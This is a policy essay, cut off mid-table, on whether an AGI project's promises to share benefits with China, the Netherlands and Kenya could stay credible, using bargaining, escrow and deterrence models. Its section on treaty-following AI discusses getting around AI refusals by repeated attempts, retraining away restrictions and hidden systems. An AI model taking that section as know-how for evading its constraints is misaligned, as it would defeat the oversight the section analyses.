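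A guaranteed share makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser gets 30 percent of what a safe winner gets, W falls to 0.7. A mutual pause can then hold when C is above 0.8, and if C is above 5.9, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

The leader and the laggard may disagree about whether to race even if both fear a catastrophe. Suppose the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning at equal speed and a 38 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. Without a guaranteed share, it races against a pausing leader unless C is above 3.6, but with the same 30 percent share, it stops racing once C is above 2.2. The share could therefore protect a leader that wanted to slow down.

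Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also find that rivals can stop racing without being paid to. In their model, advancing the frontier creates a risk of disaster that ends when both companies stop. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither will advance past a certain point. They suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China.

Dividing the prize makes the companies stop sooner but doesn't remove the incentive to advance. In one example, the companies stop by time 3.5 when the more advanced one gets a larger share. If they always split the prize equally, they stop at about time 1.0. They still advance until then because better technology makes each company's half more valuable. The companies can also race until disaster is certain if news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, or if each thinks the other may never stop.

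*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk from racing is low, they race. When it is high, slowing down to match safety research is an equilibrium (no company gains by changing course alone), and racing regardless of the danger isn't. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Slowing down is harder to sustain if companies can hide their strongest models for a long time.

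In this model, the source of the payment also matters. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, safety research advances at half the top speed of development, and the risk is constant once capabilities outrun safety. The companies can keep to the safe pace if the risk is at least 0.5. If an outside subsidy cut β to 0.5 and left α alone, that threshold would rise to 0.75, because racing together would be more profitable for both. A payment from the winner to the loser would avoid this, since it would reduce α as well as β.

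These results depend on whether one side's restraint reduces the total risk. If China would deploy an equally dangerous system a week after the United States decided to wait, Tan's model is the better guide. If China would see the pause and stop too, restraint reduces the risk. Tan also contrasts the paper with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. It would therefore be better to agree on a guarantee early, when both sides can still slow down together. In the final weeks before AGI, the guaranteed share needed could approach half the prize.

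### What this means for China, the Netherlands and Kenya

Of the three, China is the only one whose decision to race could change much under a guarantee. Suppose the project makes $1 trillion a year and China thinks it has a 20 percent chance of winning. Compensating China for giving up that chance would take about $200 billion a year, but Forethought's formula would provide only $8.9 billion. If losing to the United States would also do China harm equal to half the value of AGI, the required payment would rise to about $300 billion. Security assurances could lower that amount, so they should be central to any offer to China. Adding compute or model weights would be risky, because it might either reassure China or improve its chances enough to keep it racing.

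The Netherlands isn't racing, but its lithography machines could help China catch up, so the project's members would want to pay the Dutch government to restrict sales. The payment would have to make up for the lost exports, not match the value of AGI. The Netherlands could also join other chip-making countries in a rival programme. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity between teams (e) set to 1 and abilities known and spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 75 percent. Making the Netherlands a founder of the project would be a reasonable way to keep it from joining a rival.

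Kenya would probably stay out of the race even without a payment. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. It also notes that a state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Kenya already knows it is far behind, so paying it $611 million a year would do almost nothing to slow the race, and the case for the payment has to rest on fairness or legitimacy. The exception would be if China wanted to build data centres in Kenya, because the project might then be paying Kenya to refuse to host them.

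## Why a promise may not survive the concentration of capability

A promise of $200 billion a year would restrain China only if China expected the payments to continue. The project's reason to pay would be strongest at the start, while China could still build a rival system, and would weaken as the project pulled ahead. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side foresees that the other will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

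In an illustrative example, racing now is worth 10 to the laggard, and the leader promises it 5 in each of three periods, or 15 in total, if it stays out. After the first period, the laggard is too far behind to catch up. The leader would get nothing in return for the second and third payments, so it stops. The laggard foresees this and races, because 10 from racing is more than the 5 it expects to receive for staying out.

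Promising more later doesn't help. Even if the leader offered 100 in each of the last two periods, the laggard would still expect to receive only the first 5. Paying all 15 up front also fails, because the laggard can take it and race anyway, for a total of 25. The leader foresees this and doesn't pay. If avoiding the race is worth more than 15 to the leader, the original deal would leave both sides better off, but they can't reach it.

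### Bargains under shifting power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. In one of Fearon's models, two states divide something valuable in every period, and one of them is growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise that its future demands will be moderate. But once it is stronger it will demand more, and the other state will have to give in. If the declining state expects to lose a lot of power and war would do fairly little damage, it does better by attacking while it still can. It may attack even if it has no fear of invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept later.

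In Fearon's model, each state knows exactly what the other wants, and neither is unusually greedy. So China couldn't solve the problem just by learning that the project's current leaders were sincere. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, whose leaders might have wanted to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever it had promised, and Austria would have had to accept it.

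Under Forethought's draft, a project that wanted to give China less could probably do so without breaching the treaty. It could raise the price of API access, reinvest the profits, or interpret "good standing" more strictly.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift in power has to be. Let M₁ be what the leader could secure for itself by fighting, M₂ what its rival could secure, and B the total value at stake. The discount factor, δ, is how much a benefit next period counts today. Peaceful bargaining breaks down when:

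δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − (M₁(now) + M₂(now))

The left side measures how much stronger the leader is about to become. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value the two parties save by not fighting.

Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year forever and each year's benefits count 90 percent as much as the previous year's, so B is 10. War destroys a fifth of the value. The leader has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now and a 90 percent chance from next year onwards. M₁ is then 3.2 now and 7.2 next year, and M₂ is 4.8 now. The left side is 3.28 and the right side is 2, so the rival fights. The rival expects 4.8 from fighting, but the leader can credibly offer it at most 3.52, which is all of this year's benefits plus what a much stronger leader would leave it afterwards.

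Powell applies the same condition to coups and civil wars. It should also apply to an AI race, because racing is another wasteful way for a state that is behind to secure a share before it loses the chance.

### Sharing knowledge instead of money

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from July 2022, Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that avoids this problem. GovAI lists no later version. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology.

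The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, separated by a gap in their knowledge of AI. In each period:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which has a fixed cost.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. The state that is ahead can share some of its knowledge with the other.

At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. In every later period, the winner gains and the loser loses. Until then, the two states split the benefit of ordinary discoveries they both know about, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of those only it knows about.

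Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same size. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and both go back to what they would have done without it, which is usually racing.

If the leader paid money instead of sharing knowledge, its lead would grow with each discovery. A race would then threaten it less, so it would be willing to pay less. Eventually it could stop paying without setting off a race. The laggard would foresee this and start racing shortly before that point, and the leader, expecting the race, would stop paying slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the deal can unravel all the way back to the first. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to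 race, so the leader's reason to share doesn't weaken over time.

Payments don't always fail in the model. If discoveries are rare, the laggard can expect a long run of payments even when the leader is one discovery away from stopping them, so it may be content to wait. In some cases payments work and sharing knowledge doesn't. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off. AI in 2026 fits the first condition well, but the second looks doubtful if the project expects to build AGI within a few years.

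Most of what Forethought offers to non-members, including a share of the profits, would count as payment in this model. Stafford and Trager also treat API access as a kind of compensation separate from sharing knowledge, because the recipient can use the technology without learning how it works. New medicines might be extremely valuable to China, but they also wouldn't help it get back into the race.

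### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Stafford and Trager use the term "Goldilocks effect" for cases where a deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, each state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery per period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it will probably win anyway. Both have a reason to cooperate only when the gap is two.

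The outcome depends heavily on how useful ordinary AI is. If its benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal, because research isn't worth pursuing. If the benefits are very large, both states race regardless of the gap. The Goldilocks effect appears between these cases, where even a distant laggard would keep researching and a leader with a big lead would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

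Higher stakes can make a deal easier. In the example, losing the race means a loss of 4 per period. If that falls to 1, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between the leader and its rival, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to share anything. A leader that is very worried about losing will share benefits even with a rival that is fairly far behind.

Of the three states, only China is in the race, so this result could apply only to China. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of six months into the model's units, so the United States can't use the result to judge whether China is at the right distance.

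### When one side can't see what the other is doing

The basic model assumes that each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two ways.

In the first version, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's discoveries. It can't fully use what it finds without revealing the research, and an accident would also expose it. In some cases the laggard would still gain from secret research, so the leader refuses to make a deal. In others, the laggard prefers to comply even though the leader can't check. Compliance is more likely if transformative AI is many periods away or if accidents are common or severe.

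In the second version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so it can no longer demand one old discovery for each new one. The leader shares on a fixed schedule instead. This can work, but it is fragile because a run of bad luck for the leader may close the gap and leave it with nothing to share. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses even though nobody has cheated.

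These results suggest that a deal could survive weak monitoring. But in each version only one state can hide its actions, while the United States and China would both have secrets, so a real deal would be harder to keep than either version implies.

The model also provides no support for promises about what happens after the race. Once the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps the discovery, the laggard bears the loss from then on, and neither side has any further moves. The laggard accepts this because of the technology it received along the way and the research costs it avoided. A benefit-sharing guarantee is supposed to deliver its benefits mainly after AGI arrives, a period the model leaves out.

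### What the monopoly does to the guarantee

In the deal Stafford and Trager describe, the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could resume racing. A consolidated project aims to remove that ability, so the more it succeeds, the less reason it has to keep the promises that helped it do so.

Forethought's compute limit would weaken China's bargaining position even if everybody complied. Some of China's best researchers would probably move to other work, and after a few years the country might need a long time to rebuild a frontier programme. China would already have given the project what it wanted, while most of the payments to China would still be to come.

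The project could preserve China's threat by sharing enough knowledge to hold its own lead at six months. Its promise would then be believable, but its monopoly would be insecure, and it would have little time to slow down for safety work. It would also give away some of what it most wants to protect, such as better training methods. Letting the lead grow to several years would give the project more time, but China would have to rely on the project's goodwill.

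The Netherlands would keep its leverage only as long as the project needed its lithography machines. That need could last for decades, or end within a few years if the project's AI designed a replacement. Kenya has no leverage to lose, so the project's growing lead would hardly change Kenya's bargaining position. Its payments would depend on goodwill from the first day.

### How quickly the time to respond runs out

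A state can enforce a deal only if it has time to react when the other side breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this time changes during a pause in which a leader and a follower both stop advancing their AI.

The follower is six months behind the leader when the pause begins. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to absorb as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. Catching up would take 8.61 months if the programme started 12 months into the pause and 5.74 months if it started 24 months in, even though the visible gap between the countries would be unchanged.

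Those figures are the leader's time to respond to a breach by the follower. An excluded state would care more about its time to respond to a breach by the leader. Gan assumes this is 12 months in the main example, but also tries a version in which it shrinks as compute grows.

| Time to respond, in months | Start of pause | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader responding to a follower six months behind | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
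| The same, if the follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Follower responding to the leader, if a breach becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

When countries have less time to respond to a breach, they have to detect it faster. In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of detecting a breach in time is enough to deter it, because a country that is caught ends up in the open race. Maintaining that chance costs more as the time to respond shrinks. At month 18.9, the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.89 months, and the necessary monitoring begins to cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8,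 and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and the calculation treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the same model, a follower that overtook the leader would still be slower afterwards and would reach the next major milestone second. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's breach would achieve little.

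Gan's model also describes a pause, whereas a consolidated project would keep building. China's time to respond would probably shrink faster in that case, because the project would be gaining capability as well as chips. More generally, the visible gap is a poor guide to how secure a deal is. Powell's examples mostly involve changes in power that each side can see coming, but in Gan's model the danger grows while the published test scores stay the same.

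*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using chips to enforce AI agreements, warns that agreements resting on verification alone become unstable if a short breach could bring a decisive advantage before anyone else could respond. If verification worked almost in real time, though, a breach would have to bring that advantage within hours. That seems much less likely than a breach that brings it over several months.

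### Attacking before the promise comes due

A rival that expects to lose its leverage can race, accept the guarantee, or attack the project while it is still strong enough to do so.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) makes war more likely if ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. States would see a rival's ASI project as a threat to their survival, and a limited cyber or conventional attack might look less dangerous to them than letting it finish. According to the paper, a state can avoid this risk only if its rivals don't understand what ASI would do, if it keeps the project secret, or if its rivals believe they can win the race themselves. A public treaty setting up a consolidated project would reveal both the project and what ASI would do, and it would involve asking China to give up the prospect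 of winning the race.

If each state would race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) only because it expected the other to, better verification could prevent the race. This gives some reason for optimism about an agreement under which nobody builds ASI. Under a benefit-sharing guarantee, however, one side keeps building, so a state outside the project, such as China, could verify every detail of it and still have good reason to fear the result.

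In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed ASI. Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it did expect this, would take action that delayed American development by at least six months. Together these estimates imply a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese interference, which could range from cyberattacks on training runs to sabotage and missile strikes, with the milder actions much more likely. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down in response at 60 percent, which makes the chance of all three events about 25 percent.

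These are one researcher's judgements, and China has strong reasons to hold back. It might fear nuclear escalation, or believe it could copy American advances quickly enough. It also has no obvious moment to strike, because AI improves gradually. But even a 10 percent chance of an attack on data centres would be a serious drawback of a project that offered China too little.

The threat of attack also gives China some leverage that doesn't depend on catching up in AI, and this leverage might last a long time. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a decisive strategic advantage would require the United States to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and it isn't clear that AI could achieve this against a nuclear power. If China's nuclear deterrent survived, the project would still have to respect China's most basic interests. The deterrent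 might protect China from an attempt to overthrow its government, but it would be a poor way to enforce benefit-sharing, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over withheld benefits.

### Reputation

One reply is that a project would keep its promises in order to protect its reputation. If it cheated China, other states would be slower to sign agreements with it or rely on its models.

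Patell and Guest explain why concern for reputation may not be enough. Even an aggressive government must stand to lose more from a damaged reputation than it would gain by breaking its word. Otherwise it could behave well until its lead was secure and then do as it liked. Reputation also matters only if other states will have chances to punish bad behaviour later. Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

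Past behaviour is also a weak guide, because a government that has honoured its treaties while other states could punish it hasn't shown how it would act once they couldn't. Concern for reputation would therefore deter breaches best in the early years, while the project still needed foreign chips, markets and talent. It could plausibly protect the Netherlands during that time. It would also deter small breaches better than a single large one that left nobody able to respond.

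### Domestic politics

Voters, courts or legislators might hold the members to their promises, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. The people in charge would also change. A promise made in 2027 would have to survive five presidential elections to last until 2045. Leaders who never wanted enormous power may also want it once they can have it.

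Domestic pressure is more likely to hold the project to its promise if somebody influential would lose money from a breach. American companies that sold AI services in Kenya would lobby to keep the market open. Nobody in Washington would have a similar interest in sending Kenya its annual dividend, so a guarantee of trade would probably have stronger defenders than a guarantee of cash.

This assumes that voters and courts can still restrain the government. Katzke and Futerman argue that control of ASI would also give whoever held it unprecedented domestic power, perhaps more than democratic checks could withstand. In that case, the domestic safeguards would fail at about the same time as the foreign ones.

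### The low cost of generosity

Perhaps the strongest reason for optimism is that a very rich project could keep its promises at almost no cost. Kenya's $611 million would be 0.06 percent of a $1 trillion profit, or 0.005 percent if profits grew to $12 trillion and the payment stayed the same.

The members would need to care only a little about other people to think this worthwhile. Suppose an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. American incomes are about forty times Kenyan ones, so an American should favour a small transfer to Kenya if they care about a Kenyan's welfare at least 2.5 percent as much as their own. If AI made Americans ten times richer and left Kenyan incomes unchanged, 0.25 percent would be enough.

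The weakness of this argument is that rich countries can already be generous quite cheaply, and most still miss the United Nations aid target. Greater wealth might change this, but people often compare themselves with their neighbours and find new uses for their money. Forethought's guarantee also wouldn't become cheaper relative to the project's profits, because it is a percentage of them. A fixed sum would, but Kenya would then keep falling further behind.

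Patell and Guest note that sums which look very large today might seem trivial after explosive economic growth. This would make payments easier to keep up, but also make financial penalties easier to ignore.

The important question for China is whether the project would leave it alone. Delaney observes that even if the United States could overpower China, it might not find doing so worth the trouble. A confrontation would divert resources from rapid growth at home, sacrifice gains from trade and perhaps put American cities at risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to ASI, acknowledges that a rival would find a share of the new abundance far more attractive than the risk of nuclear war, but explains that the rival would have to depend on the leader's goodwill for its independence.

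The argument that a rich project will share because it gives up little by doing so is therefore most convincing when the recipient is harmless and the benefit is plentiful. Kenya could reasonably expect some money, medicines and access to older models, though it couldn't count on any particular amount. The argument is weaker for things that stay scarce however rich the project becomes, such as the best orbits for solar power or influence over other governments. It is weakest for large cash payments to China. The project might easily afford $200 billion a year, but still have a security reason to withhold it, because that much money could pay for a new frontier programme.

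### A slower or shared lead

Powell's condition depends on how fast power shifts, so a slower project could make more believable promises. In the earlier example, the leader's chance of winning a war jumped from 40 to 90 percent within a year, and the rival preferred to fight. If the same change took ten years, at five percentage points a year, fighting at the start would still be worth 4.8 to the rival. But the leader could credibly offer it up to about 6.8, because the rival would receive most of the benefits while it was still strong.

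A shared lead might have a similar effect. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, since this makes an attack on it less likely. Delaney describes a version in which the United States and China develop AI slowly and together, each able to disrupt the other's work if it breaks the rules. This would make promises to China much easier to believe, but it would do less for Kenya, because two powers that hold each other to the rules could still agree to stop paying everyone else.

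Both approaches conflict with the reasons for consolidation. Many supporters want a large American lead so that the project can slow down safely, but that lead also makes its promises hard to believe. A project that shared its lead with China would need China's cooperation to slow down. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the project might also be unable to spread the shift in power over ten years, or even one.

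The problem is easier if nobody is sure how the race will end. Patell and Guest argue that China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then. If China has enough of these doubts, modest reassurance could keep it from attacking. Persuading China to close its frontier programme would take much more, because the same doubts would give it reason to think it could still win.

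## Ways to make the guarantee hold

As the project's own reason to share benefits with China weakens, something else must make it keep its guarantee. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes two ways to make a promise hold. A soft commitment changes the incentives, for instance by imposing a fine for a breach. A hard commitment removes the option of breaking the promise, as when a general burns the army's boats so that it can't retreat. Soft commitments are easier to arrange, but they work only while the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating.

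A device that holds before the project has a clear lead may fail while the lead grows, or after a decisive strategic advantage.

Spending heavily doesn't prove good intentions. Patell and Guest point out that a government planning to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful government does, so it would be willing to spend as much to look harmless. This applies to both a single large gift and regular payments that continue whatever the giver does. A more promising approach is to make the giver put up something valuable that it gets back only if it keeps its promise.

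### Money in escrow

In escrow, the project deposits assets with an independent custodian, who releases them when agreed conditions are met. This solves the problem in the earlier example, where racing was worth 10 to the laggard and the leader stopped paying after the first of three instalments of 5. Suppose the leader deposits all 15 at the start, and the custodian releases 5 in each period that the laggard stays out of the race. Because the custodian holds the money, the leader can't save any by stopping payment, and the laggard can't take the full 15 and then race. The laggard accepts because staying out is now worth 15 to it, compared with 10 for racing.

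Realistic sums would be harder to raise. Suppose the project owes China $200 billion a year, and each year's payment is valued at 90 percent of the previous year's. Replacing the whole stream would take a deposit of $2 trillion, which the project would have to raise before earning its windfall. A smaller deposit could always cover the next two years of payments, or $400 billion. After a default, China would then have two years before the money ran out, which helps only if it could rebuild a frontier AI programme in that time.

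By the same calculation, Kenya's $611 million a year is worth about $6.1 billion, which the project could pay up front. Kenya can't race the project to develop advanced AI, so the usual objection to paying early, that the recipient may use the money to race, doesn't apply.

The custodian and the assets should both be outside the host state's control. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022, so China would look closely at where the custodian was based. Gold would be safer than US government bonds, which would be a poor choice because the United States could refuse to honour them.

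The conditions for release also have to be easy to observe. In Tan's deposit scheme, a state that deploys uncertified AGI loses its deposit even if no harm follows, because after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect. A missed payment to China would be an easy trigger to observe, but covert interference in Chinese politics would not.

Escrow works well before the project has a clear lead, if somebody can fund it. As the project grows richer, a fixed deposit matters less to it. Tan accepts that a leader might rationally forfeit the deposit to gain total dominance. Even then, the recipient would keep whatever the custodian had already paid out, and might also receive the rest if the project couldn't reach the custodian.

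### Why a share of future profit depends on the host state

Issuing shares early gives an excluded state a legal claim before there are any profits to fight over. Bostrom argues that existing property law may be more reliable and quicker to use than a new institution created for AGI.

But a shareholder's claim depends on the law of the state that hosts the company. If that state is the United States, the company has to pay American tax on its profits before it distributes them, and China receives its share only if the government lets the money leave the country. A special tax of 80 percent would cut China's $8.9 billion a year to less than $1.8 billion, even though China would keep all its shares. China could sue, but an American court would hear the case under laws that Congress can rewrite.

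Bostrom suggests that the company could put its intellectual property in overseas holding companies and some of its data centres abroad, and that treaties could protect foreign investors. He also suggests that influential Americans who owned shares would have a reason to oppose confiscation. This last protection is weaker if the confiscation targets only one country. American shareholders would fight a tax on everybody's profits, but if Congress cancelled only China's shares, their own would become slightly more valuable.

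China could sell its shares before relations soured, perhaps to Americans, who would have no reason to fear a law against foreign shareholders. But a quick sale would give China cash up front instead of future payments, and it could spend that cash on racing.

Equity protects outside states reasonably well while the company needs foreign capital. The protection weakens once the company can fund itself, and after the company gains a decisive advantage, the value of the shares depends on how far the host state chooses to honour them.

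Another option is to tie payments to revenue, so that they fall due on a fixed date without a vote. Suppose the project has revenue of $3 trillion and reinvests its entire $1 trillion profit. Shareholders receive nothing that year, but a 3.3 percent levy on revenue still raises about $100 billion.

Recipients could collect part of this levy themselves. When a Kenyan hospital bought API access, for example, Kenya's tax authority could divert part of the price to a common fund, so some of the enforcement would happen outside the United States. The levy would not cover AI work that the project used internally or gave to its members for free. It should remain fairly effective while the project's lead grows, because sales would probably grow too, but a dominant project might not need foreign customers.

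### Leverage that excluded states keep

The Netherlands could punish a breach without a court by stopping ASML from exporting lithography machines and from servicing the ones it has already sold. Existing chips would keep working, so the damage would take time. If the project's computing power would otherwise double every year, a complete halt to new chips would leave it with half the expected amount after 12 months.

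This leverage lasts only until the project can make its own equipment. The Netherlands might give it up sooner under a deal Forethought suggests, in which supply-chain countries could promise the United States a certain number of chips. Kenya would benefit only if the Dutch government agreed to enforce the payments owed to Kenya too, and a founder that profits from the project has little reason to do so.

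China could pause its frontier programme without dismantling it. Inspectors would check that its largest data centres weren't training frontier models, while its researchers did permitted work and its best models stayed in storage. If the project stopped sharing benefits, China would restart the programme. China could carry out this threat without outside help, but the threat would weaken as the project advanced. A programme paused in 2027 might be nearly useless against the systems of 2030 unless China kept adding chips and learning new methods.

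Monitoring a paused programme could also make the end of the race more dangerous. Tan argues that reliable verification calms a race while the laggard is clearly far from AGI. But if the laggard already has a system it could deploy and sees that the leader is about to reach AGI, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan would therefore combine verification with a guaranteed share of the prize.

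The project could also put some of its data centres in the recipient's territory. Bostrom notes that a foreign government could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. A small country might not need many. If a thousandth of the project's computing power earned a thousandth of a $1 trillion annual profit, it would earn $1 billion a year, which is more than Kenya's payment. The project would then lose money by cheating Kenya, even if it remotely locked the seized chips so that Kenya couldn't use them. However, it could avoid most of the loss by moving the chips out first, and a dominant project might take them back by force. Forethought's draft rules out this option for excluded states because it puts all the project's computing power in founding countries.

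Bostrom also describes a kill switch shared by several countries. Each country has a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With 12 countries and a minimum of five messages, any eight or more countries could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages. Forethought suggests giving keys to founders, but giving them to excluded states as well would protect those states much better and could work even when the project was far ahead. But the United States might remove the switches or secretly build data centres without them. Forethought's split model weights would work similarly, since two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

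Both sides can limit their losses by moving in small steps. China might shut down a tenth of its frontier computing each time a payment arrived, and switch it back on if one was late. This works well early on, when neither side risks much on any one step. But while China can restart its chips, the project can't unlearn what it has discovered in the meantime. Even if the project promised to go back to weaker AI systems, Barnett and Scher think compliance would be difficult to verify. China should also be wary of shutting down the final tenth, because it would then have nothing left to withhold.

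### Judges, treaties and votes

An independent panel would judge a recipient's good standing more fairly than the project's own voters. Members and non-members could each appoint a third of the panel and choose the final third together. The panel's most important rule would cover payments during a dispute. If payments continued until the panel ruled against the recipient, the project couldn't save money by making vague accusations. The panel couldn't force the project to pay, but its ruling could release money from escrow.

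Ratification makes a promise only slightly harder to abandon. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, but Congress can override it in domestic law with a later statute, and presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking Congress. Barnett and Scher want any agreement halting AI development to survive domestic political changes better than the Iran nuclear deal did. A notice period for withdrawal would help if it were longer than the time China needed to restart its AI programme. The treaty would also have to stop the project from racing ahead during that period.

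The treaty could set penalties in advance, such as a tariff by every recipient country on the project's products after a missed payment. The recipients would then not have to agree on a response during a crisis. They would still have to act together, because a country such as Kenya would hurt itself far more than the project if it alone put a tariff on AI-designed medicines. Each country would also be tempted to let the others bear the cost.

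Recipient states could vote on changes to their own benefits, so that the members would need the consent of most of them before cutting payments or API access. Company law often protects one class of shareholders from the others in a similar way. The United States might accept this more readily than a foreign veto over deployment, because it wouldn't slow the project down. The treaty should also base payments on revenue. Otherwise, the project could avoid paying recipients by reinvesting all its profits, without changing the terms.

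These institutions would work best before the project had a clear lead, while other states could still punish it for ignoring the institutions' decisions. As the lead grew, the institutions would mainly make a breach obvious. Once the project had a decisive advantage, the panel and the vote would have force only if the members respected the rules.

### AI systems that refuse to break the agreement

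Once AI systems do most of the project's work, its leaders may need those systems' help to break a promise. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would violate a specified treaty. The idea extends the "law-following AI" of O'Keefe et al. (2025), which would refuse illegal orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaty-following agents could produce "nearly irrevocable" commitments to share AI's benefits.

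Most devices weaken as the project gains power, but treaty-following AI might get stronger as the project comes to depend more on AI. It suits promises of restraint better than promises of money, because an AI system can refuse to hack Kenya's power grid, but the project may be able to withhold Kenya's annual payment without an AI system doing anything. The designers could partly fix this by making the systems that run the project's finances refuse to pay anyone else until they have paid the recipients. Another gap is that *Treaty-Following AI* covers agents that governments deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work, while Forethought's project would hire companies to develop its AI.

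A treaty-following agent would use computing time to check whether its plan was legal before acting. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this proposal, which assumes that the AI can reflect on legal questions and reach a decision.

Current models don't follow legal rules reliably enough. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of whether leading models obeyed EU law in realistic tasks. Telling the models which jurisdiction applied, and giving them the text of the law and examples of breaches to avoid, raised average compliance only from 31 to 44 percent. The best model reached 70 percent. If an AI refused treaty-breaking orders 70 percent of the time, and each attempt were independent, an official who tried ten times would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Training might work better than instructions, but it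 would have to hold up against a government determined to get around it.

A convincing demonstration wouldn't be enough to reassure an excluded state. Drawing on the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe, it would need to know that:

- The AI systems it knows about refuse hostile orders, even when a skilled user tries to trick them.
- Nobody has retrained these systems since the inspection. Anyone with the weights can do this cheaply.
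- The United States has no secret AI systems. Checking this might mean tracking a large share of the computing power in the country.
- The systems will help build only successors that have the same restrictions.
- The United States can't attack using technologies that AI helped to invent but that work without it.

China has the experts to test some of this, but they would need a lot of access, and the United States would worry that they might learn how to build better models. Kenya would have to rely on international inspectors.

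Making AI systems pass on their restrictions would also carry a serious safety risk. Patell and Guest warn that developers may need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, which this mechanism is designed to make harder. It could also lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

### Whether hard commitments are possible

Barnett and Scher say that hard commitments to share benefits are "likely technically infeasible". They say this in passing, in a list of ways to reduce racing between nations, and don't argue for it. They suggest looking into soft commitments, such as setting aside computing power or API use for other countries, or collaborating on research. They also ask, without answering, what recourse a state would have if a party with unilateral control of AI development broke its promise.

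Maas and Olasunkanmi are more hopeful, but only if developers and governments can overcome the technical, legal and political obstacles. Patell and Guest, who fall in between, think no single measure is likely to be enough but several together might be. But they add that reassuring a rival that felt certain of overwhelming American power might also take technical breakthroughs.

Barnett and Scher are probably right about promises that a project would have to keep after it became dominant, because nobody currently knows how to build a mechanism that such a project couldn't remove. But this matters less if the project delivers more of the benefits early, in forms that are hard to take back. Early delivery suits Kenya well but does much less for China, whose main concern is what the project might do to it later.

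### How long each device lasts, and what it costs in safety

The table gives rough estimates of how well each device would hold if the project wanted to break its promise.

| Device | Before a clear lead | While the lead grows | After a decisive advantage | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow abroad | Strong if funded | Moderate | Weak | Low, unless the money pays for a rival programme |
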